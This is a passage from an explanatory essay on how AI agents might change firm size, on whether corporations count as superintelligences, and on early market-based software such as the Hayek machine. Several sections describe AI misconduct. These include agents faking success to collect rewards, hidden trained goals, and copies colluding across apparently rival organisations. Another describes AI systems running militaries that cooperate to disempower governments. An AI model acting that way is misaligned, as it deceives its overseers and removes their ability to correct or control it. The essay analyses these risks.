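Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. The giant-firm result depends most on the assumption that coordination ability stays the same as a firm grows. If y is 1.05 for a thousand copies, the model uses 1.05 for a billion too. In practice, copies might queue for the same database, or the delay in combining their results might grow, as in Radner's model of processors adding numbers.

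In the model, the price of computing also stays fixed however much a firm buys, but a company that used most of the world's chips would probably drive up their price. Imas and colleagues list limited capacity, regulation, competition among AI providers and rigid supply contracts as reasons a single firm would be unlikely to take over in reality.

Customers are outsiders to a firm, and the model's assumptions prevent the giant firm from overcharging them for long. Every firm just breaks even, and a challenger can replace the whole industry if somebody would gain and nobody would be worse off. A real company that was the only supplier might be able to keep overcharging, especially if a rival had to become equally large to match its costs. The model can help explain why AI firms might become large and productive, but it provides no evidence that they would treat their customers well.

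### Are the limits to growth human?

Hadfield and Koh suspect that the obstacles to unlimited growth are intrinsic to people but not to AI. People cannot communicate everything they know, and most dislike work, so employers have to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk. If this is right, a coordination ability above 1 is more plausible for a group of AI agents than for a group of people.

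They also describe how growth could lead to more growth. A firm's agents produce records of their work, which the firm can use to train better agents. Every copy can have the improvement at once, whereas a hospital that trains a nurse improves only that nurse. A model that has learned one industry might also be useful in another, which would encourage firms to expand into new fields. In an economic model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, making it cheaper for one company to maintain many different capabilities can suddenly turn an economy of specialised firms into one with a few very broad firms.

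The argument about communication goes too far, however, because agents still have to read what they receive. The argument about shirking is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that never tires may still pursue the wrong goal. Hadfield and Koh warn that developers cannot be sure what goal their training has produced, and they compare this with an employment contract that cannot cover every situation.

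Hadfield and Koh also worry that errors could be correlated across the whole economy, not just within single firms, because many firms may use the same model. Their example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

### Who should run the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, also expect larger firms, but for a different reason. They focus on Hayek's point that useful knowledge is scattered among many people. A café manager knows what the neighbourhood likes and which suppliers are reliable. If a distant head office owns the café, it cannot run the café well without the manager. The manager also has less reason to learn more about the neighbourhood, because they would have no café to run if negotiations with head office failed. In the paper's model, both do better overall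 if the manager owns the café.

AI could change this by turning the manager's knowledge into data. Head office could then hold both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and coordinate its decisions with those of other branches. For two cafés, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is better if:

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which head office's coordination of the cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could realise without head office. If α is 0.2, central ownership does better when λ exceeds 1.6. It may also do better at lower values of λ, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

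Head office also has to be able to digest all this data. If there are N similar cafés and it can handle only K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still 0.2. If head office can handle ten, λ has to exceed 12, which is hard to imagine for a chain of cafés. If AI lets it handle all 100, λ only has to exceed 1.2.

Detailed central control of this kind is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and even hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' market share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The cookie company is good evidence that central control is feasible. The retail figures are weaker evidence that it caused retailers to grow, since chains can also grow through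 takeovers or bulk buying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also recognise that knowledge can move from the centre to local businesses. If an independent café could rent an AI model with the expertise of a large chain's head office, it would have less reason to join the chain. They still expect central control to prevail where local decisions strongly affect each other. Such strong effects seem more likely among power stations on one grid than among cafés in different towns.

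### Can AI gather local knowledge?

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI does not make central planning viable for a country or a company, because AI can collect information but some knowledge exists only in the situation where somebody uses it. In an example Davidson borrows from the economist Lynne Kiesling, most people could not say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they had to choose, perhaps at an airport with a free drinking fountain or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Head office cannot collect this preference in advance, because it does not exist yet. A Project Syndicate commentary similarly reads Hayek as arguing that markets discover or even produce new information, as well as processing existing information.

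Chatterji and colleagues answer a different version of the objection, that people cannot put much of their knowledge into words. Older software needed explicit rules, so nobody could automate a senior lawyer's instinct for a complex case. Machine learning systems learn from data instead, and can acquire skills that neither people nor machines can explain. Chatterji and colleagues call this machine-tacit knowledge. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and another machine can acquire it by copying them, whereas the lawyer's instinct would take years to pass on to a colleague.

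This reply works for the lawyer but not for the sparkling water. A better reply about the water is that the seller does not need to know the walker's preference in advance either. A café manager sets a price, watches who buys and adjusts it, and an AI system at head office could do the same. Its success would depend on how much information it gets from the café. The manager may notice a thirsty customer who looks at the price and leaves, but the sales data will not include that customer.

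Part of Davidson's case is out of date. It relies on a 2023 finding that language models cannot generalise beyond their training data, but AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, whose answers were not in any data. This does not settle the dispute, because inventing a proof is different from knowing what a particular customer wants.

Davidson also uses an argument from the economist Murray Rothbard that would limit the size of even a very well-informed firm. A steelmaker that owns an iron mine can tell whether the mine is worth running by comparing the mine's costs with the market price of ore. If one firm owned every mine, ore would have no market price, and a firm that owned everything could not tell whether any of its activities were worthwhile. This problem would not stop the giant firm in the model by Imas and colleagues, because that firm supplies only one market and still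 buys computing at outside prices. It could arise if the firm also owned all the chips.

Davidson's historical example can support either side. In 1924, General Motors discovered during a downturn that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a system of dealer reports and hired an outside company to supply data on new registrations. Davidson concludes that even a large company needs information from outside markets to plan well. But General Motors responded by sending more local information to headquarters, which is what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make easier.

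### Cheaper markets

AI agents might also shrink firms by making it cheaper to buy from other companies. Shahidi and colleagues point out that transaction costs come largely from tasks that AI agents could do at very low cost, such as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance. A company that employs designers to avoid renegotiating every project might then hire them job by job. They expect large changes in what companies make and what they buy, but do not commit to predicting that firms will get smaller.

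Coase's remark about the telephone shows why they are right to be cautious. The furniture maker in the earlier example stopped at twenty in-house tasks because managing the twentieth cost £15, as much as arranging an outside purchase. Suppose each task costs 75p more to manage than the one before. If AI agents cut the cost of arranging a purchase to £3 but do not reduce management costs, the firm should keep only four tasks in-house. If they also cut management costs by four-fifths, the twentieth task costs £3 to manage, and the firm stays at twenty. If management costs fall further, the firm grows.

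Market costs may also fall less than one would expect from the low price of an agent. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to AI shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. A platform might also require customers to use its own agent, which could steer them towards whatever earns the platform the most profit.

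Agents that serve their owners well can still harm outsiders. If agents let job seekers send personalised applications with almost no effort, each job seeker has a reason to send hundreds. Employers then have to read far more applications and may find it harder to pick out the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms might have to charge for some actions or limit them, so that people take them only when they are serious.

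### What researchers would need to measure

To predict whether AI firms will be large or small, researchers first need to know how output changes as a team of agents grows. Imas and colleagues want benchmarks to measure how much identical copies produce together when each has the same amount of computing. In their formula, the output of a large team of m agents grows roughly in proportion to m^y, so researchers could estimate y from the results. They cite early experiments by Ord that put y between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents adds only about 40% to 60% to output. At those values, their illustrative formula gives a best size of two to five agents. They note that Ord's estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason to use a team.

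It would be much harder to tell whether a very good team had crossed the threshold. If two large teams have coordination abilities of 0.99 and 1.01, only the second gains from unlimited growth. But if both grow tenfold, the second's output grows by only about 5% more than the first's. Researchers would have to detect this small difference and repeat the test at other sizes, in case coordination ability falls as the team grows.

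These tests would cover only the costs inside a firm. To compare these with the costs of trading, researchers could give the same job to agents with one owner and to agents with different owners, who would have to find each other, agree on terms and check each other's work. The researchers would need to record the full cost in both cases, including mistakes and disputes. If the cost of trading falls faster than the cost of managing, firms could shrink even while their agents get better at working together.

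Headcount would be a misleading measure of firm size. According to research that Imas and colleagues cite, start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable companies, but a company with ten employees might run ten thousand agents. Imas and colleagues therefore propose adding rented computing to the headcount. Measuring size by sales can also give a different result. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence that companies that invest heavily in information technology have grown mainly in sales rather than staff.

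Researchers would also need to record who makes decisions, because a large company can be less centralised than a small one if, for example, it lets each branch set its own prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose testing whether companies that adopt AI become more centralised. To judge the effect on outsiders, researchers would need direct evidence on prices, quality and harm to third parties, because size and centralisation are poor substitutes. Hadfield and Koh note that a large firm does not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers.

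## Arguments from analogy: are corporations already superintelligent?

People often compare companies with AI without using any economic model. They argue that companies are already superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any person, and draw lessons for AI from how companies have turned out. Some conclude that AI will be as ruthless as the worst companies, while others conclude that it will be as tolerable as most of them.

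*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book describes. A speed superintelligence can do what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves if it gains more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all, just as a dog cannot do algebra. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually develop the others.

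Companies most resemble collective superintelligence, but whether they qualify depends on what they are compared with. Bostrom's definition, reproduced in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires the group to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Today's companies are current cognitive systems, so none can qualify. The claim is much easier to defend if companies are compared with one person. Bostrom allowed that humanity today might be approaching superintelligence by Stone Age standards.

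### The case that they are

The economist Glen Weyl uses the easier comparison. In a November 2025 talk, covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that people lack on their own. One example was kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. Nobody can teach every line worker how to make a whole car, so managers have to guess which information matters most to each worker. Workers who understood their place in the process could better improve their own step.

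A group can have such capabilities without being an agent with aims. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, the philosopher Christian List says an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on the environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public square fails this test, even if it flows in patterns that nobody planned. A company can pass it, since it tracks its environment through accounts and market research, sets targets, and has staff who act on them. List thinks groups like this were arguably the first artificial agents, long before computers.

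In his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations very old and very slow AIs. Each has an overt goal, such as making cars or selling insurance, and an implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Companies usually make money by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they change their surroundings instead, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams. They can also replace anyone who works for them, including the chief executive.

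Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, made a related argument in an essay the same year. In a passage that Boucher quotes, Chiang suggests that technology executives who fear a ruthless AI are really imagining unchecked capitalism. In another passage, quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), Chiang calls it ironic that people hope to give AI a sense of ethics when society has failed to teach corporations one. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) agrees with both writers.

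Together, these points make a serious argument. A company can do things that none of its members can, outlive all of them, and pursue an aim that few of them care about. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Stross blames about one and a quarter million deaths a year on a system of car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers. That system has no shared targets or plans, so it fails List's test just as the crowd does. Road deaths are better evidence that markets neglect harms nobody pays for, like the smelter's pollution, than that a machine with its own goals is running the world.

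### Broader, but not much deeper

Arbital accepts that companies are superhuman at work that divides well, such as aircraft design, but it compares corporate strategy to Go, which does not divide well. It says companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. Arbital offers no data for this, but it points out that hardly any companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. It suggests that the results might embarrass overconfident managers.

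Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, explains why adding people helps less with such work. Specialists broaden a team's knowledge, but a rocket company's engine design still depends on how good its engine designers are. A company can also ask many people for ideas and choose the best. In a simple version of Miles's model, the quality of one person's idea averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten independent ideas averages about 115, the best of a hundred 125, and the best of a thousand 132. Real colleagues tend to have similar ideas, so the gains are smaller.

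A group also has to recognise the best idea when one of its members proposes it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but that helped win the game. Miles thinks a company playing Go would have rejected that move even if an employee had proposed it. The difficulty of recognising good ideas may be why Garry Kasparov beat a team of players from around the world at chess.

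AISafety.info makes the bolder claim that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. But a group can contribute to a discovery without having the idea itself. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), observes that Einstein could not have derived the theory either if he'd needed to farm or hunt for food.

Recognising good ideas is a much less serious problem for AI in some fields. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, can confirm a proof that no expert would have thought promising. A thousand agents can therefore each try a strange approach, and their owner can keep whichever works. There is no such checker for a merger or a military strategy. AI teams should be able to surpass the limits of companies first in mathematics and programming, and much later in the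 work of a board of directors.

### Six differences, tested against AI in 2026

Companies are no faster than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target. An employee can react immediately, but only at human speed, and Target may have spent months or years on the procedures that put the employee there. Miles compares a company to a disk sent by post, which delivers a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. Slowness makes companies easier to control, because governments are slow too. AI is already faster at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several books in seconds, and cite the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. An agent that has to wait for a laboratory test or a planning permit gains much less from its speed.

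Communication between people is also slow, so a company cannot merge thirty employees into one larger mind. According to Arbital, a superintelligence could work on problems that need one big brain. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every member of staff, which would remove many of the levels of management at which Williamson thought instructions get lost. Part of this is possible now, since agents can exchange text very quickly. Copies of a model can also share learning directly by averaging the adjustments to their weights. Developers do this during training, but today's models generally have fixed weights once they are in use, so agents that continuously pool what they learn at work are mostly a future prospect.

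More communication may not always help. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines that can exchange more information might not need to form such models. But AI systems that learn from human writing seem to pick up at least some human abstractions, so Lawrence's argument raises doubts about the benefits of more communication without disproving them.

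A company can train its employees but cannot redesign their brains, which is a good reason not to expect it to improve itself explosively, however clever it is. AI developers can redesign the systems that do the work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of training methods threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, which no company's wage bill matches, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

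People still direct most of this redesign, with help from AI. A rented agent team can usually change its notes, tools and instructions but not its model, which is closer to a company rewriting its staff handbook. AI may in the future redesign itself without people.

Exact copying of AI agents is already routine. An owner can duplicate an agent and its memory, run a thousand copies for an hour and then stop them, while a company that needs a thousand experienced staff might take years to find them. The copies share errors, though. Genewein and colleagues add that specialisation in today's agent teams is often superficial, because it consists of giving one general model different instructions. They think the teams' gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation.

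Copying can also put an AI at a disadvantage that a company's sales director never faces. *The Artificial Self* gives the example of a negotiation in which the other side can roll the AI back. If the AI objects to an offer, its opponent can restart the conversation and use what the objection revealed, while the AI has no memory of the earlier exchange.

Disagreement inside a company makes it less efficient, but it also protects outsiders. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist of people, who would object to a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. Employees can also refuse an order or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them. In 2026, human and AI workforces differ in this respect only by degree. Developers can give every copy of an AI the same training, but they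 cannot be sure what aims result. According to *The Pando Problem*, the same weights that produce the helpful character Claude could also support a sneaky one, which it calls Fraud. Perfect unity among AI agents is still hypothetical, but an owner with bad intentions may need only agents that rarely refuse.

Finally, companies are restrained by rivals, governments and trading partners about as capable as themselves. Arbital describes how an AI project with a two-month lead could escape this restraint. If its AI made research ten times as fast while its rival continued at the old pace, the project would make 20 months of ordinary progress in those two months. This has not happened. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other. But competition protects outsiders only while the rivals do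 not cooperate. Cotra also describes a scenario in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries work together to disempower both governments.

### One economy or one system?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one project could pull ahead like this. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, possibly within weeks. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon, so a few design changes can apparently make an enormous difference. An AI that found such changes could use its new intelligence to find more.

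Hanson replied that progress normally comes from many small innovations, which spread as firms trade and copy each other. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster than before, but no single farm or factory outgrew everyone else. Hanson thought AI might cause another jump in growth, after which the economy could double in months or less. He expected many firms to share in that growth, so in this view what becomes superintelligent is more like a market than a single mind.

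They disagreed partly about how much of intelligence consists of general insights and how much of detailed knowledge, and partly about how easily improvements leak to rivals. Leakage matters a lot, because a firm that makes a hundred improvements of 1% each ends up about 10% ahead if its rivals copy ninety of them, but about 170% ahead if they copy none.

AI's development since then partly supports both sides. Hanson's account fits the fact that models learn from text written by millions of people and that several companies have kept pace with one another. But one general model now does work that would once have needed hundreds of separate programs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. It is still unknown how far ahead a project would get if its AI could do all of its research. Hanson's examples, such as farming, are of limited help here because they involve enterprises that could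 not redesign their own workers.

### AI as an employee with its own aims

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described how people might gradually lose control to AI systems whose aims differ from theirs. In 2019 Hanson saw this as a principal-agent problem, and argued that the large economic literature on such problems gives no reason to expect disaster when agents become smarter. In these models, the usual cost to the employer is an agency rent, which is what the agent earns beyond the minimum needed to make the job worth taking.

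Suppose a project is worth £100 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time if the agent is lazy and 90% of the time if the agent works hard, which the agent dislikes as much as losing £8. The employer can see only whether the project succeeds, and cannot fine the agent if it fails. A £20 bonus for success is just enough to make hard work worthwhile, since working hard then raises the agent's expected pay by £8. The agent earns £18 on average for £8 worth of effort, a rent of £10. The employer keeps £72 on average, compared with £50 from a lazy agent who gets no bonus.

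Now suppose a more capable agent always succeeds when it works hard, and dislikes the work only as much as losing £5. A £10 bonus is then enough to make it work hard, and the rent falls to £5. So a more capable agent can be cheaper to control, as Hanson's argument requires.

The example depends on the employer knowing whether the project succeeded. If the agent can fake success without effort or penalty, it can collect any bonus without doing the work, and an agent smart enough to do the project well may also be smart enough to fake it. The employer must also be able to withhold payment, which is impossible if the agent can take the money itself.

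Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature in 2020 and concluded that it neither contradicts Christiano's story nor gives it much support. The models rarely include an agent who can think of actions the employer has never imagined. They usually assume that contracts are enforceable, and small changes in their assumptions often change the results. Carlier and Davidson also considered agency rents too narrow a measure of what could go wrong. Rents measure what the employer pays the agent, so they would not include harms such as a poisoned river or a government's loss of control over its army.

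Despite these objections, the literature is still useful for AI agents that people can monitor and switch off. For example, a company deciding how often to check an agent's invoices has roughly the problem that economists studied. The models are much less useful when the agent could prevent the check.

### Groups of agents, and what counts as one AI

Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence could emerge from groups of AI agents, one of four possible routes they consider, alongside larger models, new methods and self-improvement. Their standard for superintelligence is much higher than Weyl's. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A large company doesn't automatically qualify, because the group of experts is itself the size of a large company.

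The groups they imagine might be fully automated corporations, in which agents assign tasks according to their strengths, or economies in which agents trade. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect something similar, and point out that major transitions in the history of life, such as from single cells to bodies, were highly social. But evolution could not build a single cell as capable as an elephant, whereas AI developers can also make each model more capable. The biological examples therefore show that forming groups can greatly increase ability, but not that AI will advance this way.

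Genewein and colleagues leave open how far a group of identical models can gain from specialising. They also suggest that capability might grow faster than the number of agents, although in Ord's early experiments output grew more slowly than the number of agents.

One difficulty with claims about groups of AIs is how to count them. If three companies each run four agents on the same model, there is one AI counting by model, three counting by organisation, and twelve counting by running copy. A safety researcher looking for shared flaws should probably count models, and a customer who wants compensation should probably count organisations.

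In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) argues that models, running copies and characters such as Claude are all poor units for asking who holds power or who can make a deal, and proposes treating a group of copies that act together as an organisation. This is practical because people already know how to think about a company whose staff change while its contracts stay in force. *Hierarchical Agency* describes the same nesting in human life, where departments make up corporations and citizens make up states.

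The idea works less well where membership is unclear. A company's payroll lists its members, but a copy of a model might help one group in the morning and another in the afternoon, or recognise copies in a rival group as versions of itself. Variengien accepts that much depends on which notion of self AIs adopt. If copies identify with their model rather than their owner, three apparently competing organisations could act as one, and their customers would lose the protection that competition normally gives.

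### What follows for AI

Companies are good evidence that ordinary members can achieve extraordinary things together when the work divides well, and that an organisation can do harm none of its members wanted. Both lessons depend on dividing up work and responsibility, which AI agents also do, so they plausibly apply to agents too.

Company law is another useful precedent. List points out that when no individual is to blame for a harm, a court can still hold the corporation liable and make it pay. AI systems create similar gaps in responsibility, but a court cannot fine a program that owns nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", owned by humans and run by AIs, that could hold property and be sued in its own name. Victims would then have assets to claim, but the arrangement would also deter the AIs only if they cared about the corporation's losses.

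Weyl instead concludes that AI systems separated from people are dangerous, because they lack the feedback that keeps them stable, and that they are not useful either. The warning about danger is reasonable, but the claim that such systems are not useful is hard to maintain in 2026. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system on its own.

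The argument that companies are tolerable, so AI will be too, fails for a more basic reason. Companies are tolerable largely because they are slow, depend on people who can refuse, and face rivals and governments of similar strength. AI already lacks the first restraint and could lose the other two, so living safely with companies teaches us very little about living with AI. Arbital classes the argument as a case of "precedented therefore harmless".

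The pessimistic version has a similar flaw. Stross and Chiang may be right that companies pursue revenue at everyone else's expense, but an AI pursues whatever its training instilled, which need not be revenue. Their argument is stronger when a company owns the AI and trains it to make money. Some people go further and argue that companies are the real danger, so worrying about superintelligence is a distraction. Arbital replies that they would first have to show that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. Bad behavior by companies is not evidence of either, and a badly behaved company could be the first to build a superintelligence.

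## Programs built as markets

Computer scientists have built small markets out of programs since about 1980, so there is some direct evidence on whether the idea works. The earliest systems used competitive bidding but no prices.

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for a network of computers to share work without a central scheduler. A computer that has a task to assign acts as the task's manager and broadcasts a short description of it, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle computers that qualify can bid, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it rates most suitable. The winner, now the contractor, can split its task and invite bids for the parts, so a computer can be a contractor for one task and the manager of another.

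Smith simulated this on a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some computers have processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power. In one exchange, a computer offers three sensors and the manager gives it a contract to use two of them. Managers select computers that spread different kinds of sensor over their area, while the sensor computers select a nearby manager to make communication easier.

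The bids describe what a computer can do but don't include a price. The computers all share the same goal, so none has a reason to exaggerate. This is closer to a manager asking staff who can do a task than to a market. Smith relied only on simulations and called several design choices tentative. For example, a computer may have several bids open at once and must honour them all, so if it wins two contracts, one task has to wait. Preventing this would have required more messages or left computers idle for longer.

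### Programs that pay rent

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed adding prices and ownership to software. In an agoric system, from the Greek word for a marketplace, programs pay for the processor time and storage they use and charge the programs they serve. The final user pays for everything, including royalties to the programmers. If the user also owns the computer, the money circulates, but prices still show which resources are scarce.

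Suppose a result costs 2p to calculate and other programs need it 30 times an hour. Storing it is worthwhile if the memory costs less than 60p an hour. If memory becomes scarce, its rent rises and programs discard their less valuable results, much as Hayek's tin users cut back without knowing why tin is expensive. In a companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), Drexler and Miller also proposed auctioning each slice of processor time, so that urgent tasks could bid more.

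Prices can convey information that a ranking of tasks by importance leaves out. In an example from Miller and Drexler, a theorem prover and a less important simulation of fluid flow compete for the faster of two computers. The simulation needs the faster computer's special hardware, but the theorem prover would run almost as well on the slower one. A scheduler that uses only the ranking gives the faster computer to the theorem prover. In a market, the simulation would bid very little for the slower computer, making it cheap enough that the theorem prover would choose it and leave the faster one to the simulation.

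Ownership also removes an incentive for programs to copy themselves. If ten programs take equal turns on a processor, each gets 10% of its time. If one of them starts nine copies of itself, it and its copies together get 53%. In an agoric system, it would have to pay for the extra time. This matters more for AI agents than it did for the programs of 1988, because agents can copy themselves on purpose.

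Miller and Drexler's system was a proposal, though some parts of it already worked. Spencer Star had run auctions among simple trading programs, and the programs were about as efficient as people in laboratory markets. Miller and Drexler thought nobody had built a full agoric system because the overhead of accounting was too high in small systems, and because programmers had so far managed to build larger ones without markets. They expected this to change as systems grew. Today companies rent computing by the second and pay for AI models by the amount of text processed, but operating systems still mostly share out a computer's time by central rules.

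The management researcher Thomas Malone suggested that programmers could write traders that never take unfair advantage of each other. Miller and Drexler replied that this works only within something like a single firm. If programs have different authors, the authors' conflicting interests will affect how the programs behave.

### The Hayek machine

In the 1990s, Eric Baum built a market that could learn and named it after Hayek. Its agents were small computer programs, far simpler than today's AI agents. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version that starts from random code.

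Only one agent at a time owns the right to act on the problem. In each auction, every agent works out what it would do next and estimates how much the result would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward. It then keeps whatever the next winner pays. Suppose three agents solve a problem with a reward of 100:

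| Agent | Bid it pays | What it receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 60 from the second agent | 30 |
| Second | 60 | 80 from the third agent | 20 |
| Third | 80 | Reward of 100 | 20 |

The first agent has no previous owner to pay, so its 30 leaves the system and the three agents gain 70 in total. Only the third agent receives the reward directly. The others earn money by leaving the problem in a state that another agent can profit from.

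Suppose a useless agent tries to act between the first and second agents. It has to bid more than 60 to win the auction, but it improves nothing, so the second agent will still pay it only 60 and it loses money. An agent that could do the second agent's job equally well might bid 70, sell for 80 and make a profit of 10. Such competition pushes bids up towards what each position is worth. As Baum noted in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the price comes to estimate future reward.

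Rich agents create randomly altered copies of themselves, give them starting money and take about a tenth of their profits. Agents whose wealth falls below their starting money disappear. Agents also pay a tiny tax on each instruction they run, which favours efficient programs.

### Why property and conserved money matter

John Holland had already designed a system, the bucket brigade, in which payments pass backwards along a chain of simple rules. Many rules could be active at once, and they usually shared the reward. If ten active rules share a reward of 100, each gets 10. An eleventh that does nothing useful can join them and take about 9, even if it makes the system worse, because no single rule owns the result.

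Baum and Durdanovic gave one agent at a time full ownership, and the owner could refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else. They also required that whatever one agent paid, another received, with small exceptions such as the tax and the first bid. If agents accept only profitable deals under these rules, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total reward the system earns. Agents that accept unprofitable deals go broke. Their Hayek machine sustained chains of hundreds of agents, whereas Holland-style systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

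Baum and Durdanovic tested the explanation by breaking the rules. In one experiment, a higher bid made an agent more likely to win but didn't guarantee a win, and the system never solved block-stacking problems with more than six blocks. When a bug or a design change let agents create money, they learned to collect it and stopped cooperating on the real problem. When too much money left the system, the population collapsed into almost random programs. These experiments, which nobody could run on a national economy, are strong evidence that the system depended on these rules.

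However, the rules protect agents only from each other. An agent loses no money by harming outsiders if the reward leaves that harm out, as with the smoke from the two factories. Block-stacking has no outsiders, so the Hayek machine's success is evidence only about cooperation within a group.

### What it solved, and where it stopped

The main test was Blocks World. The system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks, using blocks jumbled across three other stacks and moving them one at a time. It received a reward only if the finished copy was right. In the best run, with three colours, it solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks. The other methods Baum and Durdanovic tried could handle stacks of at most eight blocks.

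About a thousand agents developed three roles that nobody had designed. The large majority were "stackers", which added right blocks. A few "cleaners" removed wrong ones, and "closers" declared the job finished. Harder problems, with ten or twenty colours, led to larger populations of up to 3,000 agents, but this does not show that adding agents improves performance on a given problem.

The 200-block result also depended on an instruction the researchers supplied, which counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the system reached about 50 blocks. With an extra instruction that made random choices, the agents discovered the exact counting rule for themselves, but it ran so slowly that after a week they could reliably solve only 20-block problems. This was still better than the alternatives, though the neural network in the comparison had only 20 units in its middle layer.

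The system did less well on Rubik's cube. Starting from a fully scrambled cube, it learned to complete the first layer and two pieces of the next, but it stopped improving after a few days. Further progress required long sequences of moves that kept the solved pieces in place at the end, and random changes to programs were very unlikely to produce them.

In Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a traffic jam, the program solved 15 of 40 puzzles across all runs, but never more than nine in one run. In one solution, the winning bids rose from 6.7 to 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, for a reward of 13. The agents could evidently detect progress towards the solution, although the last one lost money by paying slightly more than the reward.

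Baum and Durdanovic also tried agents that specialised in creating other agents. After a week, these did 30% to 50% better than a control that used random alterations, but they took so much computing that the simpler system did just as well. Getting agents to buy and sell information remained an unsolved problem.

### Why one large network won

Neural networks overtook this line of research largely because they have a better way to improve. A Hayek agent makes a random change, which is then tested by whether it makes money in the market. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates whether each weight should go up or down. A network with a million weights gets a million corrections from one calculation, which takes only a few times as long as running the network once. Graphics chips sped this up further, because they are much better suited to one large, regular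 calculation than to a thousand different programs.

This outcome was hard to foresee in 1988. Miller and Drexler cited a 1961 argument by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that if a million decisions contribute to winning a chess game, a program that gave each one a tiny share of the credit would take far too long to learn. Minsky still thought the argument was essentially correct, and Miller and Drexler hoped agents could negotiate better ways to share the credit. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, with only the results of the games as its reward. In 2019 DeepCubeA, which combined a neural network with search, solved every scrambled Rubik's cube in its developers' tests.

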